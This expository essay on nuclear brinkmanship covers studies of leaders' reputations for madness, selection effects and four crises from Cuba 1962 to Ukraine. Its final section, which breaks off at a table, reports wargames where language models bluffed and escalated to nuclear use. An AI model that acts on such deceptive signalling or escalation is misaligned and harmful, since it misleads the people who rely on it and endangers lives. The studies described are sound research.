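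Bell and Macdonald's main evidence for Pakistan's greater appetite for risk, however, is that it had a consistently bolder foreign policy and started the crisis. O'Neill warns against inferring an attitude to risk from a bold decision, and Pakistan's leaders may instead have expected India to accept the loss of a few mountain posts. Bell and Macdonald themselves suggest that Pakistan might have held back if it had known that conventional forces would decide the outcome.

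### The uses of seeming mad

Differences between leaders could matter as much as differences between crises. Ellsberg discussed this in his 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*, with Hitler as the main example. A seemingly mad ruler's threat can work even if the victim is not sure he is mad. If her critical risk is 10%, she should give way once she thinks the chance that he would carry out the threat is above 10%.

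According to an article from Tufts University, neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended that an American president behave this way, and both came to doubt that it would work for long. President Nixon tried it but won no concessions.

In her talk *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus weighed the more believable threats that a reputation for madness brings against the less believable promises. A calculation on Schelling's scale shows how the loss can cancel the gain. Suppose the victim scores 1 for successful defiance, 0 for compliance and −9 for disaster, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is mad. A mad leader will certainly carry out his threat if she defies him, so defiance is worth −2 on average. If a mad leader would leave her alone after she complied, she should comply. But if there is an 80% chance that he would attack her anyway, compliance is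 worth about −2.2, so she should resist.

The kind of madness therefore matters. According to the Tufts article, McManus found in earlier research that leaders gained more from seeming to have extreme preferences than from using extreme tactics, and more from seeming mad about one situation than from seeming mad by nature. A ruler obsessed with a single province may be dangerous to resist there, but his neighbours can hope that he will be satisfied once he has it, which they have less reason to expect of a ruler who is mad about everything.

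Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge are more pessimistic in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), which examines leaders who tried to coerce others by acting unpredictably. They argue that the tactic usually fails. The target may not notice the signal, may think it is an act, or may believe it and still refuse to give in because an unpredictable leader cannot offer reliable assurances. More alarming behaviour might get the signal noticed and believed, but it would make the leader's assurances even less reliable.

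### Measuring madness across many disputes

In a 2019 article, also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus tested the idea statistically. She measured leaders' reputations for madness by how often news reports described them in such terms, and compared the results with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She later published a correction for a coding error in her measure of military power, and the figures here come from the corrected results.

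In one analysis of 759 disputes, targets responded with force of their own in about 42% of cases. The estimated rate rises to about 59% when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. Such a reputation thus seems to stiffen resistance, as we would expect if these leaders struggle to make believable promises. But leaders with strong reputations for madness started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect disappeared when reputations were averaged over five years.

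When a leader's country had less than about 40% of the pair's combined military strength, the target was less likely to respond with force if the leader had a slight reputation for madness. McManus explains this by the same problem of promises. Conceding to a leader who seems mad is safer when he is weak, because he is less able than a powerful leader to exploit the concession and demand more. The correction substantially changed her results on military power, so this finding is tentative.

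Her data also cover the leaders being targeted, which is rare in this literature. A reputation for madness did not deter challengers. In an average year, a country had a 0.7% chance of starting a dispute with a particular other country. For a leader who would otherwise face that chance, the estimates imply a chance of about 1.1% with a slight reputation for madness and about 6% with a strong one.

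Other states may have confronted these leaders early because they feared what the leaders would do later. Aggressive leaders may also make enemies who then call them mad. McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before and controlled for how many disputes the leader had recently started. The result also held among pairs of countries that had fought or threatened each other in the previous 15 years, although the effect was smaller. These checks make it less likely that the reputation merely reflects an existing quarrel, but they cannot rule it out.

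When challenged, leaders with strong reputations for madness responded with force about 22% of the time, compared with about 42% for other leaders. This could mean that supposed madmen are easier to deter than they look, but a leader who does not respond with force may have ignored the threat and carried on instead of complying.

The finding is also fragile. When McManus counted only the top 5% of reputations as "strong", the effect reversed, and these leaders appeared more likely to fight back, though the evidence was weak. In a model that accounted for which disputes happen in the first place, the effect shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The results on who starts disputes also depend heavily on a few people. Of the 20 observations that most affected those results, 12 involved the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein.

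Even a firm result would apply to leaders' reputations in the press, not to what they wanted or believed. Newspapers might call a leader mad because he enjoys danger, holds an unusual grievance, or misjudges the odds. A threat of shared disaster should affect each of these leaders differently.

### Clues in a leader's past

A leader's life before taking office can be studied without knowing how any later crisis turned out. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis did this in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), with data on the backgrounds of more than 2,000 heads of state and government who held power between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes, as were former rebels.

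Both patterns are plausible signs of risk-taking, but the reasons for it may differ. A rebel who bet his life on a small chance of victory and won may enjoy gambling or trust his luck too much. A soldier who has never been in combat may use force readily because he underestimates the harm that would follow. Better evidence of the danger might restrain the soldier but have no effect on a rebel who already knows the odds and welcomes the risk.

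These are also averages for large groups, and most former soldiers and rebels do not start a war in any given year. The main outcome measured is whether a leader starts disputes, not whether he gives way when threatened. A threatener could use biography to adjust its first estimate of a target's critical risk, but it would still need evidence about the particular leader and what he wants.

### The crises that never happened

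All these studies use data from confrontations that took place, and the leaders in them are not a representative sample. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible targets would give way to a 20% risk of disaster and 20 would not. A threat carrying that risk would succeed against 80% of them. But if the threatener recognises 15 of the 20 who would not give way and leaves them alone, the threat succeeds against 80 of the 85 targets challenged, or 94%. A study of only those 85 confrontations would overstate how well the threat works against all 100.

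Targets select themselves out of the data too. If 70 of the 80 cautious targets give way quietly before anyone records a crisis, the records will contain only 10 successes and 5 failures. The recorded success rate is then 67%, which makes the same threat look less effective than it is. Researchers cannot calculate the true rate without knowing how many targets dropped out at each stage.

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* uses this kind of selection to explain part of the dispute over Kroenig's result. A larger arsenal is associated with victory in crises between states with arsenals of similar size, but it gives no advantage when the arsenals are very unequal. A state with a far smaller arsenal could be annihilated in a nuclear war, so it will usually concede before a crisis begins, unless conceding would also threaten its existence. The weak states that enter crises are therefore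 the ones prepared to raise the risk. According to Perkovich, Sechser and Fuhrmann similarly found that nuclear-inferior states often took the greatest risks in serious crises, as the Soviet Union did over Berlin.

*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* used new data on the nuclear balance and found no reduction in the number of crises that weaker opponents start against states with superior arsenals. If superior arsenals frightened those opponents into caution, they should at least start fewer crises.

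In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser found that nuclear compellent threats succeeded about 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), they focus on selection and argue that this average combines two situations. In the first, a state can see a crisis coming and stay out of it. States that enter anyway tend to be well matched in commitment and strength, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand, and the result depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. In the second, the threat surprises the target, which has not yet allowed for the threatener's weapons in its plans, so a large advantage in those weapons is more likely to make it give way.

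The same reasoning applies to a target who accepts danger. If he expected a threat when he began his project, he has already decided that the prize is worth at least the risk he foresaw. Repeating the threat gives him no new information, so the threatener would have to show him a larger danger than he expected. If he never considered the threat, his boldness so far is weak evidence of how he will respond, and a fairly small risk might still stop him.

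## Four crises: Cuba 1962, the Sino-Soviet border 1969, Nixon's alert 1969 and Ukraine 2022

Leaders don't write down the highest risk of disaster they would accept, but for a few crises historians can read what they told their colleagues about the danger, sometimes on the day they had to decide. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 left the fullest records. The Sino-Soviet border conflict and President Nixon's secret nuclear alert both peaked in October 1969. Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine began in 2022, and most of the important papers are still secret. The same questions apply to all four crises: who raised the risk, how much of it they controlled, what the leader who seemed readiest to run it wanted, and what he did.

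### Hidden dangers around Cuba

Khrushchev secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in the summer and autumn of 1962. An American spy plane photographed them in October, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded their removal. Thomas Blanton, writing in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (2024), describes how declassified documents overturned American writers' long-held view that cool American brinkmanship had defeated a reckless Soviet move. The Kennedy administration had also raised the risk before the crisis, by trying to bring down the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, through assassination plots and a covert campaign called Operation Mongoose. A Pentagon paper of July 1962 listed staging a provocation and invading as an option. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1989 that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion.

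Khrushchev said afterwards that he had sent the missiles to save Cuba. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok accept that he took a great risk but doubt that he had weighed it. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, they judge the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" that needed improbable luck to succeed. On that reading, he seems more like a leader who underestimated the danger than one who enjoyed it.

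Neither government fully controlled its own forces. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each had a nuclear torpedo. McNamara had assured Kennedy that the navy would drop only small signalling charges to bring them to the surface. Sailors who thought these too weak packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes, which kept them from exploding until they had sunk to the submarines' depth. Vadim Orlov, an officer on one of the submarines, later recalled that his captain thought war had started and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, but that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

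These dangers were real, but they could not help either side bargain. Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating a recognizable risk, and Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. McNamara learned of those weapons only in 1992. They would have made an invasion catastrophic, but they did nothing to deter one because Moscow had kept them secret.

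### How Khrushchev's price moved

The Soviet leadership met repeatedly during the crisis, and officials took brief notes. On the night of 22–23 October, Khrushchev and some colleagues briefly considered using short-range nuclear weapons if American forces landed, according to the summary of the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) and *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the notes of three later meetings, show what Khrushchev was willing to accept and how he judged the danger.

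| Date | Khrushchev's view of the danger | His terms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | The Americans are frightened, but would fire back if fired on | Remove the R-12 missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | An American attack is unlikely, though he cannot rule it out | Also demand the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan |
| 28 October | An attack may come, and Soviet forces have orders to retaliate | Dismantle the missiles |

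His demands rose and fell with how safe he felt, as brinkmanship theory predicts. Three meetings are a very small sample, and other things changed between them. But because the leader and the dispute stayed the same, the comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries in different crises.

According to the notes, Khrushchev was also willing to take out the main missiles two days before the terrifying events of 27 October, which are usually said to have made him retreat. Those events better explain why he stopped bargaining and settled in a hurry.

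One of those events was almost exactly the kind of threat Schelling had described, a threat of a war that the president did not want and might be unable to prevent. On the evening of 27 October the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive reproduces in translation, Kennedy warned that if American planes returned fire over Cuba, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop". He added that some American generals were eager for a fight.

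Robert Kennedy also made it easier for Khrushchev to comply. He offered a promise not to invade Cuba and said the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the removal secret. Khrushchev therefore faced a growing danger and an improving offer at the same time, and we cannot fully separate their effects.

Historians disagree about how much this meeting mattered. In his memoirs, Khrushchev treated Dobrynin's report as the climax of the crisis and remembered Robert Kennedy saying that the army might overthrow the president. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it, and Dobrynin's cable contains no statement that strong. The note-taker on 28 October recorded the agreement to dismantle the missiles before the discussion of Dobrynin's message. If the notes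 follow the order of events, Khrushchev gave up his demand about Turkey before he knew that Kennedy had granted it. But the notes are too short, and the agenda numbers too jumbled, to settle this.

Kennedy was looking for a way out as well. That same evening he had Rusk prepare a plan for the head of the United Nations to propose the missile trade in public, so that Kennedy could accept what was his own idea. Few officials knew this. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) describes a Pentagon study, written about two weeks later, that called the crisis "a controlled conflict" and credited the threat of military action with the success. The people who wrote it didn't know that the threat had come with a large concession, the missile trade, and they didn't know about most of the near-accidents.

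### The loss of the U-2

Earlier on 27 October, Soviet forces shot down a different U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had recently told Moscow that he would use his air defences if American aircraft attacked his bases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his decision took effect before Khrushchev and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, approved it.

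Anderson was taking photographs, not attacking. Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016) says that a lower-ranking general in charge of air defence tried to reach Pliyev, failed, and gave the order himself. Malinovsky's *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962) reported that the plane had been shot down with two missiles to keep the photographs from the Americans. The next day Malinovsky reprimanded Pliyev in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), telling him he had been "too hasty" because an agreement was emerging.

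Chance played much the role Schelling had expected, because a hurried decision depended on who could be reached. The aftermath fits Pauly and McDermott's revision of his theory. The shooting did not start a war, because Kennedy still had to choose whether to retaliate, and he held back. But it frightened both governments by making the next choice harder to predict.

Khrushchev's description of the incident changed within days. The letters of Khrushchev and Castro (1962), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, show him on 28 October blaming Castro for shooting down the plane and warning that the Pentagon would exploit it. Castro replied that his batteries had orders to fire, but that the Soviet command could explain what had happened to the plane. By 30 October Khrushchev was calling the incident "a useful act because it ended without complications". He was judging the risk by its outcome, and a leader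 who does this after every lucky escape will come to underestimate danger.

### Castro's letter

While Khrushchev was looking for terms, Castro was preparing for an invasion. On the night of 26 October, he predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours (Castro, 1962, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*). He thought air strikes on the missile sites were most likely and a full invasion less likely. He argued that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, Moscow must not give them the chance to launch the first nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. In one translation, he says "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", and in another, he says it would be the moment to consider doing so.

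The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, asked Fidel Castro whether he meant that Moscow should strike first. *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang 2017) quotes Castro's answer that in certain circumstances they should not wait for the enemy's first blow, and that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth".

The condition was later disputed. Khrushchev wrote to Castro on 30 October that Castro had proposed a first nuclear strike, which would have begun a world war. Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, reported Castro's protest that he had meant a strike only after an attack on Cuba, when Soviet soldiers would be dying beside Cubans. Alekseev answered that Moscow had understood the condition but that even then it could not use nuclear weapons automatically. In the late 1980s Khrushchev's son told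 some Americans that Castro had wanted an immediate strike. Deseret News' *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990) reported that Castro's newly published letter contradicted this. The letter asked Khrushchev to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear war, not to strike immediately.

According to the *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), Khrushchev told Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, that Castro's letter had left him "completely aghast", and that only someone ignorant of nuclear war or blinded by revolutionary passion could talk that way. In the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, McNamara recalled that Castro told him in 1992 he had known Cuba would be destroyed. If Castro remembered his own thinking correctly, ignorance does not explain the letter.

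A third explanation fits the letter better than either of Khrushchev's. Castro thought an attack was coming whatever he did. If he put the chance at 90%, a threat to invade could add at most ten percentage points to the danger. Under occupation he would also lose his government and the revolution, so nuclear war may have seemed hardly worse. But he did not suggest a nuclear strike in response to an air raid, and on 28 October he agreed to hold his anti-aircraft fire while negotiations lasted. He was close to undeterrable only if he faced an invasion, and a believable promise not to invade would have addressed that directly.

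Castro's willingness to see Cuba destroyed frightened his ally Khrushchev. Khrushchev told Novotný that the warning of an imminent attack was one reason he had acted so quickly. He wrote back to Castro that the Cuban people would have perished heroically, and added, "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die". Zubok, in *Mikoyan's Talks*, also contrasts Soviet pragmatism with the Cubans' defence of their sovereignty and revolutionary standing. An ally who accepts catastrophe can weaken his own side's bargaining position by frightening the partner who controls the weapons.

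Moscow had promised Cuba nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons. In November Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, decided that the promise had been a dangerous mistake. Having seen what Castro might do with the weapons, the Soviets took them home rather than try to change his attitude to risk.

### Mao's paper tiger

Khrushchev also used the crisis to mock Mao Zedong's claim that imperialism was a paper tiger. He told Novotný that it was "a tiger that can give you a nice bite in the backside". Mao had spoken of nuclear war so calmly that he shocked other communists. In 1955 he told the Finnish ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the earth, it would hardly matter to the universe. At a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in 1957, he said that a nuclear war might kill half of mankind, but the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone.

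Mao had good reason to exaggerate when he spoke as though no shared risk could stop him. China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964, and until then its best defence against American nuclear threats was to seem unimpressed by them. In the same Moscow speech, he advised communists to scorn their enemies in the long run but to take them seriously in each battle. He also acted more carefully than he spoke. When his forces shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, he ordered them not to fire on the American ships escorting supplies.

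By 1969 the Soviet Union had become China's main enemy. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about 30 men. Each government accused the other of starting the fight. Most historians now hold China responsible, including Lyle Goldstein in *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001) and Yang Kuisong in *The Sino-Soviet Border Clash of 1969* (2000). They disagree more about China's motive. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Mao meant to deter Moscow after its invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before. Yang puts more weight on Mao's wish to mobilise the Chinese public. In both accounts, Mao wanted a small, sharp clash and did not expect a major war.

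Soviet forces hit back hard on 15 March. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership a few days later, a Chinese operator refused to connect him. Moscow wanted talks, and over the summer it backed its invitations with force and veiled nuclear threats. In August its troops destroyed a Chinese unit on the Xinjiang border. Five days later a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The CIA director, Richard Helms, then told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about such a strike.

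According to Gerson, Chinese leaders did not take Soviet threats seriously until this news. On 28 August they ordered the border regions to prepare for war. On 11 September Zhou Enlai, China's premier, met Kosygin at Beijing airport, and the two agreed to avoid further clashes and hold border talks. China publicly confirmed the talks in October.

China's leaders had agreed to talks, but they feared that Moscow would use them as cover for a surprise attack, perhaps on 20 October, the day the Soviet delegation was to begin work in Beijing. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin Biao, the defence minister, went to Suzhou, while Zhou stayed behind to run the government. Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse and go on high alert. It is unclear whether Mao approved this order beforehand, partly because Chinese officials had good reason to blame Lin in their accounts after he died fleeing the country in 1971.

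Mao's professed tolerance of risk thus looks much higher than the tolerance he acted on. A man who did not care whether half of mankind died would have had little reason to leave Beijing. But his move from boldness in March to caution in October need not mean that his attitude to risk had changed. A leader with a critical risk of 10% will attack a border patrol if he thinks the chance of a major war is 2%, and negotiate once he thinks it is 20%. On this reading, Mao underestimated Moscow's reaction to the ambush rather than welcomed it.

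The evacuation is also ambiguous, because leaders may scatter out of fear or to survive a war they are ready to fight. The return to negotiations is better evidence of caution. Moscow had modest success in persuading China to negotiate and stop fighting, but China conceded very little in the talks, and the two countries did not settle the eastern border until 1991.

It is less clear whether a threat that leaves something to chance produced it. The border clashes created some danger of an uncontrolled war, but the nuclear hints concerned a strike that Soviet leaders would order deliberately. Some of those leaders may have been serious. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack. Some historians treat his account cautiously and think Moscow was mainly bluffing, but Chinese leaders could feel threatened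 without knowing whether it was.

The Soviet threat got China to negotiate, but it also helped push China towards the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival. A group of Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study the danger suggested improving relations with Washington, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

### An alert without a demand

While Chinese leaders were leaving Beijing, Nixon was trying to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to settle the Vietnam War. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, he had spoken of a "madman theory", under which the North Vietnamese would make peace because they believed he might do anything. The historian Jeffrey Kimball, in the History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, traces part of the idea to Khrushchev. Nixon called Khrushchev the most brilliant world leader he had met, because his reputation for rashness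 "scared the hell out of people". Soviet notes of 25 October 1962, which Nixon could not have read, show Khrushchev looking for a way out of the Cuban crisis.

Nixon had warned Hanoi that he would take strong measures if there was no progress by 1 November 1969. His staff planned a large bombing and mining campaign, but he shelved it. He ordered a nuclear alert instead, which Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri describe in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). On 10 October General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told commanders around the world to raise their readiness. From 13 October the bomber force stopped its combat training flights and put more nuclear-armed B-52s on ground alert. On 27 October it began sending armed bombers, 18 in all, on long flights over Alaska and towards the Soviet Union.

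Wheeler asked for measures that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening in themselves. Nixon kept the purpose of the alert secret from the American public, allies and most of the officers who carried it out. He wanted Moscow to see unexplained nuclear preparations and connect them to Vietnam.

Soviet intelligence probably noticed at least some of the activity, but historians have found no sign that the alert changed Soviet policy. On 20 October Dobrynin came to the White House and told Nixon that Moscow was ready to begin talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Nixon lectured him about Vietnam. Neither Moscow nor Hanoi then offered the concessions Nixon wanted, and the alert ended on 30 October.

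William Burr and Kimball, in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015), conclude that the alert was meant to help end the war in Vietnam. Because of its timing, others have asked whether Nixon was really trying to restrain Moscow from attacking China, an explanation Burr and Kimball reject. Soviet leaders could not comply with a demand they did not recognise, and the disagreement among historians with access to American files suggests that a Soviet analyst would have found the alert's purpose hard to guess.

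Henry Kissinger, who helped Nixon plan the alert, had warned in a 1957 book, quoted by Kimball, that deliberate ambiguity might suggest that the United States did not intend to resist at all. In 1969 Soviet leaders could see Nixon withdrawing troops from Vietnam and large crowds protesting against the war on 15 October, and strange bomber movements were weak evidence against the impression that the United States lacked resolve.

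The alert had other defects. Its main target was North Vietnam, whose leaders had already accepted enormous losses, and Moscow could not simply order them to give in. It also created little visible danger. Sagan and Suri worry more about its hidden danger, since crews were handling and flying nuclear weapons under unusual conditions while relations between the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers, were at their worst. The extra risk was probably small, but the alert is still a mild example of a threat that backfires by adding danger without winning compliance.

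Kimball concludes that the madman approach has worked for some rulers but did not work for Nixon in Vietnam. The case is a poor test of pretending to be reckless, since the intended audience may not have noticed Nixon's signals. It also provides little evidence of what happens when a leader really is reckless and his opponents know it.

### Russia's threats and Western aid

In the Ukraine war, Russia is making the threats and also seems more willing to run risks. When it invaded on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. Three days later he announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. In September, with his army retreating, he said that he would use every available means to defend Russian territory and that this was "not a bluff". He then declared four partly occupied Ukrainian provinces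 to be Russian.

Putin wanted to control Ukraine and to keep Western governments out while he did it. He partly achieved the second aim. NATO sent no combat troops and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting at Russian aircraft. President Biden repeatedly said that he would not risk a third world war for Ukraine. But in December 2021, before Putin made any of these threats, Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight there. The West's refusal to fight may therefore owe more to the existence of Russia's nuclear arsenal than to anything Putin said about using it.

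The threats may have had more effect on which weapons Ukraine received and when. In March 2022 Washington rejected a Polish plan to hand over fighter jets through an American air base, saying that Moscow might see it as escalation. That summer it sent rocket launchers but withheld their longest-range missiles. Western governments decided in January 2023 to send tanks. The longer-range missiles began arriving that October, and F-16 fighters arrived in 2024. In May 2024 Biden allowed limited strikes inside Russia with American weapons, and in November he allowed strikes with the longer-range missiles as well. Russia responded by loosening its published conditions for nuclear use and firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

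If fear of escalation caused these delays, the threats gave Russia valuable time but did not stop the aid. The aid was also slow because governments had small stocks, Ukrainian crews needed training, and leaders had to persuade their own legislatures. Without the internal records, nobody can say how many months of delay came from fear of nuclear escalation.

Supplying weapons gradually also changed what Western leaders believed. Suppose they initially thought there was a 20% chance that Putin would carry out his threats, and that if he was serious, each step had a 50% chance of provoking him. One step without retaliation would lower that 20% to about 11%, and a second would lower it to about 6%. A leader who repeatedly draws lines and then tolerates their violation teaches his opponents to discount the next one. But this inference holds only if every step is equally provocative. Putin might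 have tolerated tanks, jets and missiles but used a nuclear weapon to prevent the collapse of his army or the loss of Crimea.

Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50% if Ukraine trapped the Russian forces around Kherson. Washington privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences. Russia withdrew from the city in November without using a nuclear weapon, although Putin had declared it Russian territory six weeks earlier. Like Mao, Putin had claimed to be readier for catastrophe than his actions showed. He may have been bluffing all along, or the American warning, Chinese and Indian disapproval, or the chance to withdraw his troops safely may have changed his mind.

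Political scientists disagree about the lessons of Ukraine. In a 2023 exchange with Pauly and McDermott, Janice Gross Stein argued that the United States had threatened a severe conventional response to any nuclear use, rather than matching Putin's threats or giving in to them. That threat is easier to believe than one of nuclear retaliation and leaves less to chance. Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that brinkmanship threats hardly matter, because they bring neither leverage nor escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect was still unclear. They saw a kind of balance, in which NATO stayed out of the fighting, Russia did not attack NATO, and the West supplied arms while Russia endured the consequences. They also suggested that Russia might not be very good at leaving things to chance.

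That last suggestion has some merit. Putin's threats mostly concerned decisions he would make himself, and he kept his nuclear forces under firm control. The more genuine dangers came from incidents he did not publicize. On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Moscow called it a technical malfunction, and the British government publicly accepted this. A year later the BBC reported that the pilot had misunderstood an instruction from the ground, thought he had permission to fire, and launched two missiles, one of which missed. As with the U-2 over Cuba, someone far below the leadership had nearly started a much larger conflict. This time both governments played the incident down, and a threatener gains no leverage from an accident that he, like his target, wants to pass off as harmless. Britain resumed the flights with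 fighter escorts.

### Four crises that ended safely

The four cases are a biased sample because none of them ended in nuclear war. If each of four crises carried a 20% chance of disaster, there would still be a 41% chance of surviving them all, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how dangerous such crises are. They are also weak evidence about leaders who would never give way, because a confrontation with one who had both the weapons and the opportunity might have destroyed the archives needed to study it.

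The four cases are not independent of one another. Nixon had studied Khrushchev, his alert overlapped with the Sino-Soviet crisis, and every government involved in the Ukraine crisis knew about the Cuban one. The cases suit this subject because their leaders talked or behaved as if they welcomed danger, so they are not evidence of how common such leaders are.

The records are uneven too. For Cuba, historians can compare what Khrushchev said privately on successive days. For China in 1969 they rely heavily on memoirs and selected documents, and for Putin mainly on speeches and leaks. Khrushchev looks more cautious than Putin, perhaps partly because his private words are available.

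A single case can still show that something is possible, though not how often it happens. Castro's letter proves that a national leader could recommend nuclear war to an ally who had nuclear weapons, and Mao's conduct proves that a leader who makes alarming speeches may also take precautions. Scholars have inferred too much from one case before, with the First World War. In his introduction to the exchange with Pauly and McDermott, Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's complaint that the whole theory of accidental war depended on one reading of July 1914, in which statesmen supposedly lost control of events. Trachtenberg thought the German chancellor had kept control and then chosen to stop using it. If he was right, a threatener has to worry about a leader who does not seek catastrophe but deliberately stops trying to prevent it.

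## Nuclear crises simulated with language models

Historians have few nuclear crises to study, and none that ended in nuclear war. Researchers can simulate many more by having large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models lead invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models.

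In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises that developed over many turns. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

### How the games worked

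The models led two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Alpha had more warheads but a smaller army than Beta. Its leader was cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Beta's leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, which Alpha's briefing described as "dangerously high".

Each turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation, its own judgement and its rival's honesty, then predicted the rival's next move, and finally chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time and saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. A model could therefore bluff, and Payne could measure how often it did. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time.

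The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory. A side won outright if it built a large enough lead. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

Payne also added accidents. Once a side took any nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that side's action with a more escalatory one, up to three steps higher. That side learned that the escalation was accidental, but its rival saw only the action.

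### What the models did

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic attacks on cities in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. Their mildest action was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did in about 7% of moves.

The 95% figure is a share of games rather than moves. It appears to count any game with a move at or above the step for limited nuclear use, though two of the higher steps are only threats. An average game had about 31 moves, so if each move independently had a 9% chance of reaching that level, about 95% of games would include at least one such move.

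Threats rarely worked. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After moves at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to Payne's main text and 14% according to his appendix. He concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but his count for conditional threats combines opponents who escalated with those who carried on as before. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the low success rate partly reflects that model's lack of credibility.

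Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy, much as Nixon had. It won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models, which trusted its signals less than each other's.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a distant 40-turn limit. The other twelve had limits of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. The table gives the average move on Payne's scale, where all-out conventional war is 100, the first nuclear step is 125 and limited nuclear use is 450.

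| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average move without a deadline | Average move with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

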